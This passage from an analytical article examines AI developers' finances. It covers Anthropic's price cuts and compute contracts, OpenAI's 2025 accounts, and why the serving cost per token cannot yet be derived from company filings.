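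Without the price cuts, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so the cuts lowered the average price by roughly 3.4%. Four such quarters would lower it by 13%, whereas in the MIT series the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

These figures are compatible because Anthropic compares the prices of new and old versions without adjusting for improvements in capability. It also doesn't seem to count a price reduction when a customer switches to a cheaper model with last year's score, though such switches account for much of the fall in a fixed-score series.

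The average price per token that Ramp's customers paid Anthropic fell much more, by 22% between early August and September. Caching and switches between models affect Ramp's average but probably not the $600 million. Also, a price cut made in September lowers only one month of a quarter's revenue.

Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion over the quarter, so changes in usage must have added about $6.0 billion before subtracting the effect of the price cuts. Some of that could have come from customers switching to more expensive models without buying more tokens. Anthropic doesn't report how many more tokens it sold.

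### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

Zitron reported OpenAI's financial statements for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors calculates that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its total costs.

OpenAI paid Microsoft, its largest supplier, $17 billion (half of $34 billion), which is more than it received from customers. The calculation that gives a lower bound of 42% for Anthropic would give about −30% for OpenAI, which is too low to be useful. The payments to Microsoft covered training as well as serving, and perhaps included a share of OpenAI's revenue.

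One can try to separate the two with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. If OpenAI bought all of that from Microsoft, about $8 billion of its payments to Microsoft remain for serving and everything else, and the margin is 39% of revenue. If it bought only $6 billion of it from Microsoft, $11 billion remain and the margin is 16%. Both margins leave out the 19% of the cost of revenue that went to others. The result depends too much on the assumed split to be a useful estimate.

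The price Microsoft charges OpenAI may not be a market price either. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so it can gain from OpenAI's success as well as from the rent, and an outsider can't tell whether an unrelated company would pay the same for the same chips.

OpenAI's net loss was roughly $40 billion larger than its operating loss, and Anthropic's accounts have a similar gap. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, but its operating loss was $1.3 billion. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it owes become more valuable, and the accounts record the increase as a loss. The company doesn't pay out any cash for this loss, so neither company's net loss is useful for estimating the cost of compute.

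### Checking a bill against the supplier's filing

A customer's compute expense is its supplier's revenue, so the supplier's accounts can confirm the customer's. SpaceX, which now sells compute from the data centres of Musk's xAI, disclosed a contract with Anthropic in its prospectus. According to Your AI Reference (2026), which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

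At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, or 38% of Anthropic's compute expense for the third quarter. This is a large but believable share for one supplier, so the two filings are consistent. Anthropic might also count the contract as a short-term commitment, because either side can end it in 90 days. It would then make up three quarters of the $5.0 billion. But the contract runs to 2029, so Anthropic could just as well classify it as long-term.

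The supplier's terms can also change the apparent trend. Zitron argues that Anthropic's second-quarter profit looked better than it otherwise would have because the company paid a reduced rate for compute in two of the months. If the reduction was on the SpaceX contract, it saved Anthropic at most two full monthly payments, or $2.5 billion. Adding that back would lower the second-quarter ratio from 2.08 to 1.43, making the third quarter's 1.72 an improvement. The actual saving was probably smaller, since a reduced rate is not zero, but a discount of about $1.2 billion would be enough to account for the decline between the two quarters.

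The contract confirms that Anthropic's bill is $1.25 billion a month, but SpaceX doesn't disclose how many chips Anthropic rents, so the price per chip-hour is unknown. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the fee would rent about 860,000 chips. xAI announced Colossus 1 as a cluster of 100,000 chips, and if Anthropic rents that many, it pays about $17 per chip-hour. Later reports put the cluster's size higher, which would lower that rate. The chips may also be newer than DeepSeek's, and Anthropic may be paying extra for capacity at short notice, either of which could push the rate above $2.

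Less information is available about the larger suppliers. By early November, Anthropic had not filed its compute contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although Strauss and O'Reilly point out that SEC rules require a company to disclose contracts it substantially depends on. Amazon did report a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly because its shares in Anthropic rose in value, but that gain is unrelated to payments for chips.

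Commitments to suppliers are an even poorer measure of cost, because they are for capacity that mostly does not exist yet and Anthropic can cancel some of them. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its compute expense in the third quarter was running at $39 billion a year, so the commitments suggest rapid growth.

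### From accounts to a cost per token

The calculation that would connect these accounts to the price of a capability starts with a simple division:

average serving cost per token = cost of revenue ÷ tokens served

Anthropic's serving costs for the first half of 2026 were $2.4 billion, but the company doesn't publish the number of tokens it served. Customer invoices provide another way to estimate the cost per token. Ramp's customers paid an average of 62 cents per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April. If Anthropic spent 15% of its revenue on serving, and that share was the same for every model and customer, a million of those tokens cost it about 9 cents to serve. Opus 4.6 customers paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens, so on the same assumptions the cost would be 15 cents.

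Those numbers are plausible and close to DeepSeek's 2025 average of 11 cents. But they depend on every model having the same margin, which is unlikely because Anthropic sets prices by what buyers will pay. Ramp's customers may also be unusual, and 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from subscriptions, which have no price per token. At least 88% of the Sonnet tokens were probably cheap cache reads, compared with 44% of DeepSeek's, so the same average would mean a higher cost for new text with Sonnet.

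An average cost per token over all models would not measure the cost of a particular capability. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The average in one quarter therefore covers largely different models from the average two quarters earlier. It could rise because customers moved to a larger model, even if every previously achieved score became cheaper to reach.

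Companies would also have to agree on what counts as inference. Generating answers during reinforcement learning uses chips in the same way as answering a customer, but it is a research cost. Companies would also need to decide how to classify free chats, employees' requests and text that one model generates to train another. Two companies with identical chips and traffic could report quite different serving costs without breaking any accounting rules.

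Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to set disclosure rules for tokens somewhat like those for oil and gas. Oil and gas producers must report how much they produce, the average price they receive and their average production cost, using common definitions. AI developers would report the same figures for tokens, and the SEC would define a token so that investors could compare companies.

This would supply the figure missing from the cost-per-token calculation, but tokens are less uniform than barrels of oil. Reports would need separate figures for new input, cached input and output, and a standard text for converting between companies' token counts.

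Calculating the cost of serving models at a fixed capability level would require the provider's cost for each kind of token on each model. The calculation would be the same as for an index of paid prices, with these costs in place of the prices. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis already record the scores and token counts, but the accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI don't include the costs. The two companies would have to work them out from internal records of which chips served which requests. They have a commercial reason to keep this information private, since a customer who knew the cost of a token could bargain harder over its price.
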